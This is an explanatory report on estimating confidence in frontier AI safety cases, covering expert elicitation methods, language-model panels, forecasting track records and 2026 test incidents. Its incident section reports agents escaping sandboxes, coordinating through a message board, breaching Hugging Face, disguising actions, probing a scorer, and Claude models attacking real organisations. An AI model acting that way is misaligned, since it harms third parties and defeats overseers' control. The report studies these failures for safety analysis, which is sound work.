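Conservative Bayesian inference requires someone to supply a starting number, such as a belief of 0.9 that a system is fault-free. A developer could simply ask a specialist, or could use elicitation, a set procedure for obtaining experts' judgements, usually as probabilities. Elicitation adds rules about how to word the questions, when the experts may see one another's responses and how to combine the answers. Delphi and IDEA mainly govern how the experts exchange arguments. Cooke's classical model sets how much weight each expert's answer gets, and an analyst can use it with either Delphi or IDEA.

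### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe how a study usually runs:

1. Each expert reads the same briefing and, without consulting the others, writes down a probability and the reasons for it.
2. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates, including the points of disagreement and the arguments of the outliers.
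3. The experts revise their estimates after reading the summary.
4. The facilitator repeats the exchange until the estimates settle.

Because the summary in a Delphi study is anonymous, nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in public. The weakness is that the study stops when estimates settle, which may happen because one argument was better than the rest or because people drift towards the middle of any group they are shown. The final figure looks the same either way. Delphi is also slow. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round study takes three to four months, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 assessment of five power plants took several hundred experts and multiple years.

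The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps the private estimates but lets the experts talk. Hemming describes the steps in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. Each member of a diverse group of experts investigates the problem alone and submits a first estimate. The experts then see how their answers compare with the group's and discuss the differences with a facilitator. Each then submits a second anonymous estimate, without having to agree with the others, and the analyst aggregates the second estimates. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and make people think critically.

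*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used IDEA to estimate how much AI would help a criminal group carry out ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each question specified the hardest exercise from a published test suite that an imaginary AI model could solve, and the experts estimated one factor in the attack, such as the chance that a given step succeeds. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability would have required 50 such answers from each expert, so the researchers left out factors whose probability was already at least 85 per cent without AI.

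If experts know the limits of their knowledge, those whose best guess is far from the group's should give wider ranges. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between this distance and the width of the range for each of nine experts, and got values from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts apparently took disagreement with their colleagues as a reason for doubt, and others hardly did. The researchers note that this checks only consistency, since all nine could be far from the truth. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

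Estimates also depend heavily on the choice of panel. In the earlier study on mapping benchmark data, two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that criminals would succeed in developing malware with an AI model's help. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the two panels' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points across the questions. A developer who had convened only one panel would not have known about this difference.

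The IDEA protocol can be tested on questions whose answers later become known. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a trial in which 76 participants in eight groups judged 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, and reports that the protocol improved their judgements. Such a trial gives some evidence about the procedure, but it does not show which members of a new panel deserve the most trust on a new subject.

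### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model tests the experts. Besides the questions of interest, they answer "seed" questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or will soon, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert states three values, which they think the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, and the truth should fall into them with probabilities 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05.

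The calibration score measures how well the results match those probabilities. Let N be the number of seed questions, p the stated probability of each bin and s the share of true answers that actually fell into it. The analyst calculates

T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p),

summing over the four bins and counting an empty bin as zero. T is zero for a perfect match and grows with the mismatch. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were exactly right would, by bad luck, get a T at least this large. Statisticians read it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that luck is a poor explanation for the expert's misses.

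Experts get a higher information score for giving narrower ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and widens it by 10 per cent at each end. The expert's score for the question is Σ p ln(p/r), summed over the bins, where p is the probability the expert gives to a bin and r is the share of the interval that the bin occupies. The information score is the average over all the questions. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole interval scores zero.

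Suppose three experts predict what percentage of tasks a new model solved in each of ten unpublished cybersecurity tests. To keep the arithmetic short, each expert gives the same three values for all ten tests. The true results are 15, 24, 28, 33, 34, 36, 37, 42, 46 and 55 per cent. The interval for the information score runs from 5 to 65.

| Expert | 5%, 50% and 95% values | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
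|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 35, 50 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.305 | 96% |
| B | 32, 35, 38 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 1% |
| C | 10, 35, 60 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 3% |

For expert A the shares are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, so the sum is 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or about 0.044. Multiplying by 2N = 20 gives T = 0.89, and a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least that badly 83 per cent of the time. Expert B gave 90 per cent ranges six points wide, but the true value fell outside them six times out of ten. Expert C's ranges always contained the true value but gave little information.

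Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. The full method also sets a minimum calibration score and gives no weight to experts below it. The minimum is chosen so that the combined forecast, scored like another expert, does best on the seed questions. In this example, that leaves only A, with a 90 per cent range from 20 to 50. Weighting the three distributions equally would give a range from about 13 to 57.

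Equal weighting can produce overconfident forecasts if the analyst averages the experts' percentiles instead of their distributions. Here, averaging the three 5 per cent values and the three 95 per cent values gives a range from 21 to 49, much narrower than the one from averaging the distributions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that in 18 of 33 real studies, averaging percentiles produced forecasts so overconfident that a test at the 5 per cent level rejected them.

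The calibration score is sensitive to single answers. If the second result had been 18 instead of 24, expert A would have had two answers in the lowest bin and a calibration score of 0.31 instead of 0.83.

It also assumes that the seed questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examines what happens when they share a common cause. If the new model is stronger than anyone expected, all ten results come out high together, and a well-calibrated expert looks wrong on all ten questions because of one surprise. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68 per cent of perfectly calibrated experts at a level meant to reject 5 per cent. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions held about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the ten questions in the example held only as much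 information as five independent ones, Calleo's simplest correction would halve T, and expert B's weight would rise from 1 per cent to 22 per cent before any minimum score is applied.

### Do performance weights hold up on new questions?

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate on seed questions. In the 2017 paper, the best expert's calibration score on a panel was typically several hundred thousand times the worst's. This is a good reason to weight experts by their performance, provided that performance on one set of questions carries over to another.

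Cooke and Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights on 45 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 44. This early evidence did not show that performance weights are better. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge them, and scored them by the same product of calibration and information that the weights maximise.

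Cross-validation deals with the first of these objections. The analyst uses some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. When they used 80 per cent of the questions to set the weights, performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would have a probability of about 0.001. The combined score was typically about 1.4 times as high with performance weights, compared with 3.4 times when the same questions were used both to set and to test the weights.

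Researchers who tested the method in other ways got less favourable results, as Colson and Cooke report:

| Study | Method | Result for performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen (2008) | Leave out one question at a time, 14 studies | Better in 9, not statistically significant |
| Lin and Cheng (2008) | The same, 28 studies | Significantly better |
| Lin and Cheng (2009) | The same, 40 studies | No significant difference |
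| Cooke (2008) | Split the questions in half, 13 studies tested both ways | Better in 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) | Every possible split, 62 studies | Better in 45 |

Cooke argues that leaving out one question at a time is biased against his method. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 per cent chance of heads and another gives it 20 per cent. The coin lands heads and tails equally often, so both experts deserve the same weight and their average is 50 per cent. If the analyst removes one tail and recalculates, the first expert becomes four times as credible as the second, and the combined chance of tails drops to 32 per cent. The analyst then uses that figure to predict the missing tail. Removing a head likewise lowers the combined chance of heads to 32 per cent. The example shows that the bias exists, but not how large it is in actual studies. Colson and Cooke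 also found that Lin and Cheng's figures differ from those of the standard software, and nobody appears to have resolved the discrepancy.

Colson and Cooke's own test also has weak points. Cooke invented the method being tested. If a study has ten seed questions and 80 per cent of them set the weights, only two are left for the test, which is too few to tell us much about anyone's calibration. When only 20 to 40 per cent of the questions set the weights, performance weights did better in just 19 or 20 of the 33 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke reasonably reply that so few questions aren't enough to identify the good experts.

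A more important point for safety cases is that performance weights were less well calibrated than equal weights on new questions, scoring about three quarters as high on calibration at the 80 per cent split. They still scored higher overall because their ranges were about twice as informative, and the combined score multiplies calibration by informativeness. That may be a fair exchange when planning flood defences on a budget. In a safety case, the worse error is a narrow range that leaves out the dangerous value, and developers have a strong incentive to prefer narrow ranges. It would make sense to report the equal-weight result next to the performance-weighted one and to explain any large gap. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, mention a further objection from Bolger and Rowe that performance weights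 are themselves uncertain, a problem equal weights avoid.

### Why AI is a hard case

Cooke's model needs seed questions, which resemble the question of interest and have known answers. A volcanologist can predict next month's gas readings, and a good record on those is some reason to trust their judgement about an eruption. For a claim such as "this model gives no real help to an amateur attacking the electricity grid", the closest questions with known answers are about test scores. An expert may predict those very well without knowing how criminals work. Questions about actual misuse would be better, but victims often keep attacks secret, and investigators can seldom tell how much an AI model contributed.

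An expert's record also goes out of date. Murray and colleagues note that two leading models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, solved about 20 per cent of the 40 hacking tasks in Cybench, and that Claude 4.5 solved about 60 per cent. Someone who learned what models can't do from the first two would have been well calibrated for only a few months. The researchers try to avoid this problem by asking about levels of ability instead of named models, so that a new model only needs placing on an existing scale. However, the scale stops at the hardest task, so the experts' answers can't distinguish a model that solves every task from a stronger one.

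A panel's size can overstate how much independent evidence it provides. AI specialists read the same evaluation reports, often worked at the same few companies, and may share assumptions, such as that fine-tuning brings out hidden abilities. If n experts are equally reliable and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. Nine experts with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent experts, and adding more at the same correlation cannot raise that number above 2. None of the three procedures removes this problem, and the discussion stage may make it worse if the same argument persuades everyone. Adding experts from other fields helps more than adding more AI specialists.

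### A panel of language models

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried replacing the experts with a language model. Their aim was to put probabilities on the defeaters in Goemans and colleagues' cyber template in a way that outsiders could repeat. The procedure is a Delphi study run by a script:

1. The script sets up 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigns them 40 roles, such as a macroeconomist or a regulatory policy analyst.
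2. Each copy receives a description of the event and gives a probability from 0 to 100 per cent. The researchers set the model's randomness high so that the answers would vary.
3. If the standard deviation of the 50 answers is below 10 percentage points, the script stops. Otherwise it sends every copy a summary of the round with the individual answers, and asks again, for at most five rounds.
4. The final figure is a weighted average, in which a copy counts for more if its answers changed less from round to round.

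Cooke weights experts by whether their answers turned out to be right. Barrett and colleagues instead weight each copy by how consistently it repeats its answers, because they regard steady answers as more credible. However, a copy that rigidly repeats the same wrong answer five times also gets a high weight.

To validate the procedure, the researchers ran it on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. All were posted after 1 December 2023, later than the model's training data, and had since been resolved. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of the human forecasters and better calibrated. This result is more impressive because the researchers used the humans' last forecasts, made when they could have had months of extra news. However, good calibration doesn't make forecasts informative. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a panel that answered "40 per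 cent" to every question would be perfectly calibrated but useless, which is why Cooke scores information as well. Most of the questions where the panel and the humans differed most were about politics and organisations, which are very different from the technical claims in a safety case.

The researchers then ran the panel ten times on each of eight doubts about the template.

| Doubt | Mean estimate that it holds | Standard deviation over ten runs |
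|---|---|---|
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 points |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a system down | 67% | 6 |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 |
| Evaluators under pressure may choose biased tasks | 66% | 4 |
| Combined scores may miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 |
| Evaluators may not foresee how others will enhance the model | 62% | 7 |
| Attackers' own data may undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 |
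| The model may scheme and get round fine-tuning | 19% | 5 |

These are probabilities that a doubt about an unfinished template is justified, not that an attack will happen. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on a real case would remove or reduce most of the doubts. They then combine such probabilities into a figure for a whole argument, which raises further difficulties.

They present the small standard deviations as a strength, and they do suggest that the method is reproducible. Another team using the same script and model should get similar numbers, which can't be guaranteed with two panels of people. But the deviations measure only how much the answers vary between runs. If GPT-4o-mini tends to answer "about 70 per cent" to any plausible worry, ten runs will reproduce that tendency. The table gives some reason to suspect this, because seven quite different doubts all received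 probabilities between 62 and 73 per cent. Several of the doubts are also too vague to check. For example, developers plainly have commercial reasons not to withdraw a product, but it's hard to say what observation would show that 67 per cent was the right figure for that doubt.

Lorenz and Fritz later tested stronger models. They asked panels of five simulated experts to predict the scores of AI systems on three cybersecurity benchmarks from the scores of other systems. Two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other systems. The ranges were much worse than the point estimates. Across the models tested, the ranges that the simulated experts called plausible contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. The quantities that matter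 for risk have no known answers, so the researchers could only compare the panels' estimates with those of people. The medians were close for most probabilities and further apart for open-ended numbers such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues, who ran simulated experts alongside human ones, found the same pattern. Their model gave lower figures than the human experts for the open-ended numbers and less uncertainty overall.

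Giving one model many roles does little to make the panel independent. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware comparison, two roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same role played by two models differed by 4.8. After feedback was exchanged, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini are therefore much closer to one expert answering 50 times than to 50 experts. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking for signs of uncertainty in the first-round spread and in the disagreement between different models.

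These simulated panels are useful to a developer mainly because it is easy to question them again. In one of Lorenz and Fritz's comparisons, the simulated experts' estimates of ransom payments were far too low. Their written reasoning showed that most of them had multiplied the share of victims who pay by the amount they pay, both of which were in the briefing, when they were meant to estimate only the amount. The researchers reworded the question and reran it, and most of the gap disappeared. A human panel would have needed another meeting. An analyst can also change the briefing or the question and rerun the panel to find out which piece of evidence an estimate depends on, or to fix ambiguous questions before any people see them.

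Cooke's test is also easy to give to language models, because fatigue doesn't limit how many seed questions they can answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) weights groups of language models in this way. It reports the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though not the best result on every measure, and the clearest benefit when some of the models were unreliable. The analyst has to make sure that the answers were not in the training data, and seed questions that resemble a safety claim are still scarce.

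A model's judgement is least useful on doubts about models like itself. It has learned from much the same public writing about AI as the human experts, so its agreement with them adds little independent support. If its training gave it a mistaken picture of what such systems can do, related models probably share the mistake. The estimate of 19 per cent for scheming raises a further problem. GPT-4o-mini was a weak model and there is no particular reason to suspect it of scheming, but a capable model that did scheme would also have a motive to give a low number. A developer who wants a simulated panel on that question should at least use models from several other companies, and treat a low answer as a reason to run further tests instead of as evidence that the doubt is small.

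## How accurate have expert judgements about AI systems been?

Most judgements in a safety case concern rare events or the future, so few have a known outcome yet. Two kinds of judgement have some track record. Forecasters have predicted numerically how AI systems would do on a test or in an experiment, and other people have since measured the results. Developers have also judged that the safeguards around their models would hold, usually without publishing a probability, and in 2026 several of those judgements proved wrong.

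### Forecasts of test scores

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers its survey from November and December 2025, which asked for the best score that any AI system would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 per cent by the time the institute published these forecasts.

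The benchmark's problems change over time, so models may do worse on later sets than GPT-5.2 did on the set for the third quarter of 2025. Lower scores would not make the forecast right, because the institute says the answer to its question will be at least 33 per cent regardless.

The size of the error is less certain. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. When the institute asked its question, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth nearly 7 percentage points, so the gap between 14 and 33 per cent is about three problems. A model with a true success rate of 14 per cent would solve five or more of 15 about 5 per cent of the time, and the best of several such models would do so more often, so luck could account for part of the gap.

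In a paper from September 2025, the institute found that both domain experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks: MATH, MMLU (which tests knowledge of many subjects) and QuaLITY (which tests understanding of long texts). This is better evidence that experts expected too little progress than an error on one benchmark alone. However, the four underestimates are not four independent pieces of evidence, because they share the kind of common cause that Calleo examined, in this case a general advance in language models.

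The forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 per cent on the programming problems by 2030. The institute hopes to identify which forecasters were most accurate on such questions, but a developer who needed an answer in December 2025 could not have known which of them to rely on.

### Forecasts of practical help

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about how much language models would help beginners in a laboratory. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares forecasts with the result of a randomised controlled trial. In the trial, Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices materials, minimal instructions and eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use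 the internet either alone or with several language models available in the summer of 2025, some without their biosecurity safeguards.

Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
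| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The actual percentages correspond to about five successful novices in the internet-only group and four in the group with language models. With so few successes, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the group with language models extends up to about 13 per cent. The superforecasters' 16 per cent is just outside that range, and the virologists' 40 per cent is far outside it. The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant, so the trial did not show that the models were useless or that they hindered the novices.

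The virologists, who know the laboratory work best, made the worst predictions. They may have found it hard to imagine how a beginner would struggle with tasks they do routinely. Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting skill may matter more here than knowledge of the field, but they draw no firm conclusion from one noisy result. They are right to be careful, because the three groups kept the same order in only a little over three quarters of cases when they resampled their data. There is a fair chance that the groups would have ranked differently with another set of forecasters.

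The two sets of results rule out a simple correction, such as always assuming that AI is more capable than experts think. A test score measures what a model can do with a well-defined problem, while practical help also depends on the user, the equipment and the time available, so experts can underestimate a model's score and still overestimate how much it helps. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and its result does not show how much later models could do. After learning the outcome, the forecasters predicted that 7 per cent of novices with language models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent if it were repeated in 2030.

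The forecasts that matter most for safety cannot yet be checked against outcomes. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

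The Forecasting Research Institute asked about 2028, but the outcome that year will probably not show which estimate was closer. The probability of a year without such an epidemic is 99.7 per cent on the lower estimate and 98.5 per cent on the higher one. It would take about 250 years without an epidemic to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters to estimate the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, before and after they learned the trial's result. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and the range of estimates narrowed noticeably. The forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the result, so the narrower range shows more agreement but not necessarily more accuracy.

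### What an underestimate does to an inability argument

If experts underestimate a model that can do the harm, an inability argument fails, and the argument includes no safeguards that could still prevent the harm.

Suppose a developer decides that a model scoring 30 per cent on a test like LiveCodeBench Pro would need safeguards. The best models score about 7 per cent, and the median expert expects 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The developer might plan to argue for several years that its models are safe because they aren't capable enough to be dangerous, and put off building the safeguards. If a new model crossed the threshold sooner than expected, an honest developer would find out when preparing its safety case. But the safeguards would not be ready, and the developer would have to delay the model or find some reason to release it without them.

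A similar error could affect a model already in use, because Buhl and colleagues' allowance for a year of better prompts and add-on software is a forecast. The institute's results do not show how well experts predict such improvements, but they give little reason to make the allowance small.

The laboratory trial suggests that a dangerous model can look safe if experts overestimate what attackers could do without it. In Goemans and colleagues' template, the pass mark can rest on specialists' estimates of what attackers could do unaided. The median virologist predicted that 30 per cent of novices would succeed with the internet alone, but only 6.6 per cent did. A developer who used the virologists' estimate as the pass mark would have accepted a model that raised novices' success to 29 per cent, more than four times the rate without it. Overestimating how much the model helps is a safer mistake,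 because it may lead to needless safeguards or delay but does not make a dangerous model look safe.

### Test environments believed to be isolated

Developers often test a model's hacking skills with its usual safeguards switched off, to measure everything it can do. This is safe only if the test environment keeps the model away from real systems. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic found that environments they had believed to be isolated were not.

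#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its tests in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the sandbox and meant to keep the agents (copies of a model working on their own tasks) separate from one another. In July, agents got past these controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

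Hugging Face caught the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI connected the activity to the breach, and it announced its involvement on 21 July.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation. It could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that it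 removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. They did not check OpenAI's own report, so OpenAI is the only source for the statement that it had tested and validated the sandbox.

OpenAI had made another judgement a few days before the breach, when it decided to resume its cybersecurity tests after an outage. Heavy activity by the agents had caused the outage in early July, and OpenAI's security team had made repairs. Another team had seen agents exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Outside experts briefed by those leaders would probably have lacked the same information.

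OpenAI had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitor for its review using what it had learned from the incident. If the current version includes those improvements, the estimate overstates what the company would have caught in July.

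#### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a simpler mistake. Anthropic believed, and told the models, that test environments built by Irregular, an outside company, had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the companies. Three Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, and for most of the time treated those systems as part of the exercise.

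Anthropic discovered the intrusions only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review its records. In six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known that the connection was open. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff found those transcripts and a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic had therefore held at least one false belief about its test environments for about six months. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no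 other case as serious.

This account still comes mainly from Anthropic. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

### Wrong probabilities, missing hazards and false facts

These cases involve three different faults: wrong probabilities, hazards that nobody listed, and false facts about the test setting.

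In the forecasts of benchmark scores and of the laboratory trial, the experts considered the right question and knew the setting, but their probabilities were too low or too high. With enough questions of this kind, an analyst can score experts using Cooke's method. An analyst can score OpenAI's or Anthropic's confidence in their test environments this way only if the companies stated a probability beforehand.

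The Hugging Face attack looks more like a hazard that nobody had fully listed. OpenAI had tried to prevent the agents from communicating, so it already knew that they might. But an estimate of the chance that one agent would escape would not have covered hundreds of agents with different tasks pooling their discoveries. Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. The difficulty of the test questions also contributed, and someone listing the hazards of a sandbox could easily leave that out. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Better calibration would not have helped if nobody had estimated the risk of these factors combining. OpenAI's account does not include the list of hazards it considered before the tests, so this classification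 is partly an inference.

Anthropic's main fault was a false fact about the test setting. An expert who reasons perfectly from a wrong description can still reach a dangerously wrong conclusion. The overall probability of harm is

P(harm) = P(isolated) × P(harm if isolated) + P(not isolated) × P(harm if not isolated).

Suppose experts correctly put the chance of harm in an isolated environment at one in a million. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the environment has an open connection, and a 10 per cent chance of harm if it does, the overall chance of harm is about one in 1,000. That is a thousand times the experts' figure, which was correct but assumed isolation. A technician who checks the connection can reduce this risk more than a panel that debates the experts' estimate. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped to reveal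 the problem.

However, correcting the facts would not have removed every concern. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models behave in ways people don't intend. But Claude Opus 4.7 had continued its attack after recognising that it had probably reached a real system. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions.

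It also mentions a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a false belief about the connection cannot explain that case.

The explanation of the Hugging Face attack changed in a similar way. According to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), OpenAI said in July that the models had gone there to get the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the models were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they already had a way to produce the answers. A developer who revises a safety case soon after an incident may therefore correct the wrong fault.

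### Are the known failures a biased sample?

A failure rate calculated from these incidents alone could make expert judgement look worse than it is. When a team correctly judges that a test environment is isolated, nothing happens and no newspaper reports it.

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious as the four incidents. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. These results make it less likely that models were regularly attacking third parties during tests without anyone noticing.

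But one decision about how to set up an environment applies to every run in it, so the transcripts cannot each be counted as a separate correct judgement. All four Anthropic incidents occurred in tests built by the same partner. By the 3/n rule, a developer who wanted to show that such decisions are right at least 99 per cent of the time would need to check about 300 independently configured environments and find no errors, and neither scan was a check of that kind.

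A lack of incidents doesn't show that a judgement was correct, either. The tests that Anthropic's first search missed had internet access, yet Anthropic found only one incident among them. The belief that the environment was isolated was also false in the other runs, but no comparable harm followed. A list of incidents therefore leaves out many wrong judgements as well as the right ones.

Some incidents may also remain undiscovered. Anthropic learned of its own only because another company had announced a breach. Searches of transcripts can miss incidents too, since Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had disguised some of their actions in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated. The alterations they saw were small, but larger ones might be harder to find. The known incidents could make developers' judgement look either worse or better than it is, and there is not yet a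 good way to estimate which effect is larger.

This problem affects forecasting panels less because they record their answers before anyone knows the outcome. The highlights they publish may still favour surprising results, and only a few of their questions about AI have been resolved so far.

A biased sample can still disprove a general claim. Anthropic and Irregular were better placed than anyone else to know whether their test machines were connected to the internet, and they were wrong for months. A developer's belief that an environment is isolated is therefore not enough to support a bottom-level claim of isolation in a safety case, especially when someone can test the connection before each run.

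## How do doubts about the parts add up to doubt about the whole?

A developer who tests the network connection before each run can be very confident in one bottom-level claim. A safety case contains many such claims, and its conclusion usually depends on most of them, so small doubts about the parts can add up to a large doubt about the whole. Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building safety cases and assessing confidence in them, includes rules for adding up these doubts. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to part of Goemans and colleagues' cyber template.

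### Logic, evidence, doubts and numbers

Assessors who use Assurance 2.0 examine the logic of the argument, the weight of the evidence and the remaining doubts before they calculate any overall probability.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) deals mainly with conventional systems such as flight controls and nuclear power generation. It requires every step of the argument to be deductive, so that true subclaims guarantee the claim above them. A developer who argues hazard by hazard must therefore add a side-claim that the list of hazards is complete, and either justify it or mark it as an assumption. The side-claim may not make the list any more complete, but reviewers can see it and challenge it. Bloomfield and Rushby hold the whole argument to a demanding standard called indefeasibility, which requires assessors to be confident that no remaining doubt could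 change the decision.

Evidence enters the argument in two stages. The developer first claims something measured, such as "the model solved 3 of 40 hacking exercises", and then something useful, such as "the model cannot help an amateur attack the electricity grid". Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the gap between the two with a wartime example. American aircraft returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. These counts did not show where armour was most needed, because they covered only aircraft that had survived. Aircraft with heavy engine damage had not come back, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines rather than the fuselage.

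To judge how strongly evidence supports a useful claim, assessors can compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. For a claim C and evidence E, one measure of this weight is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

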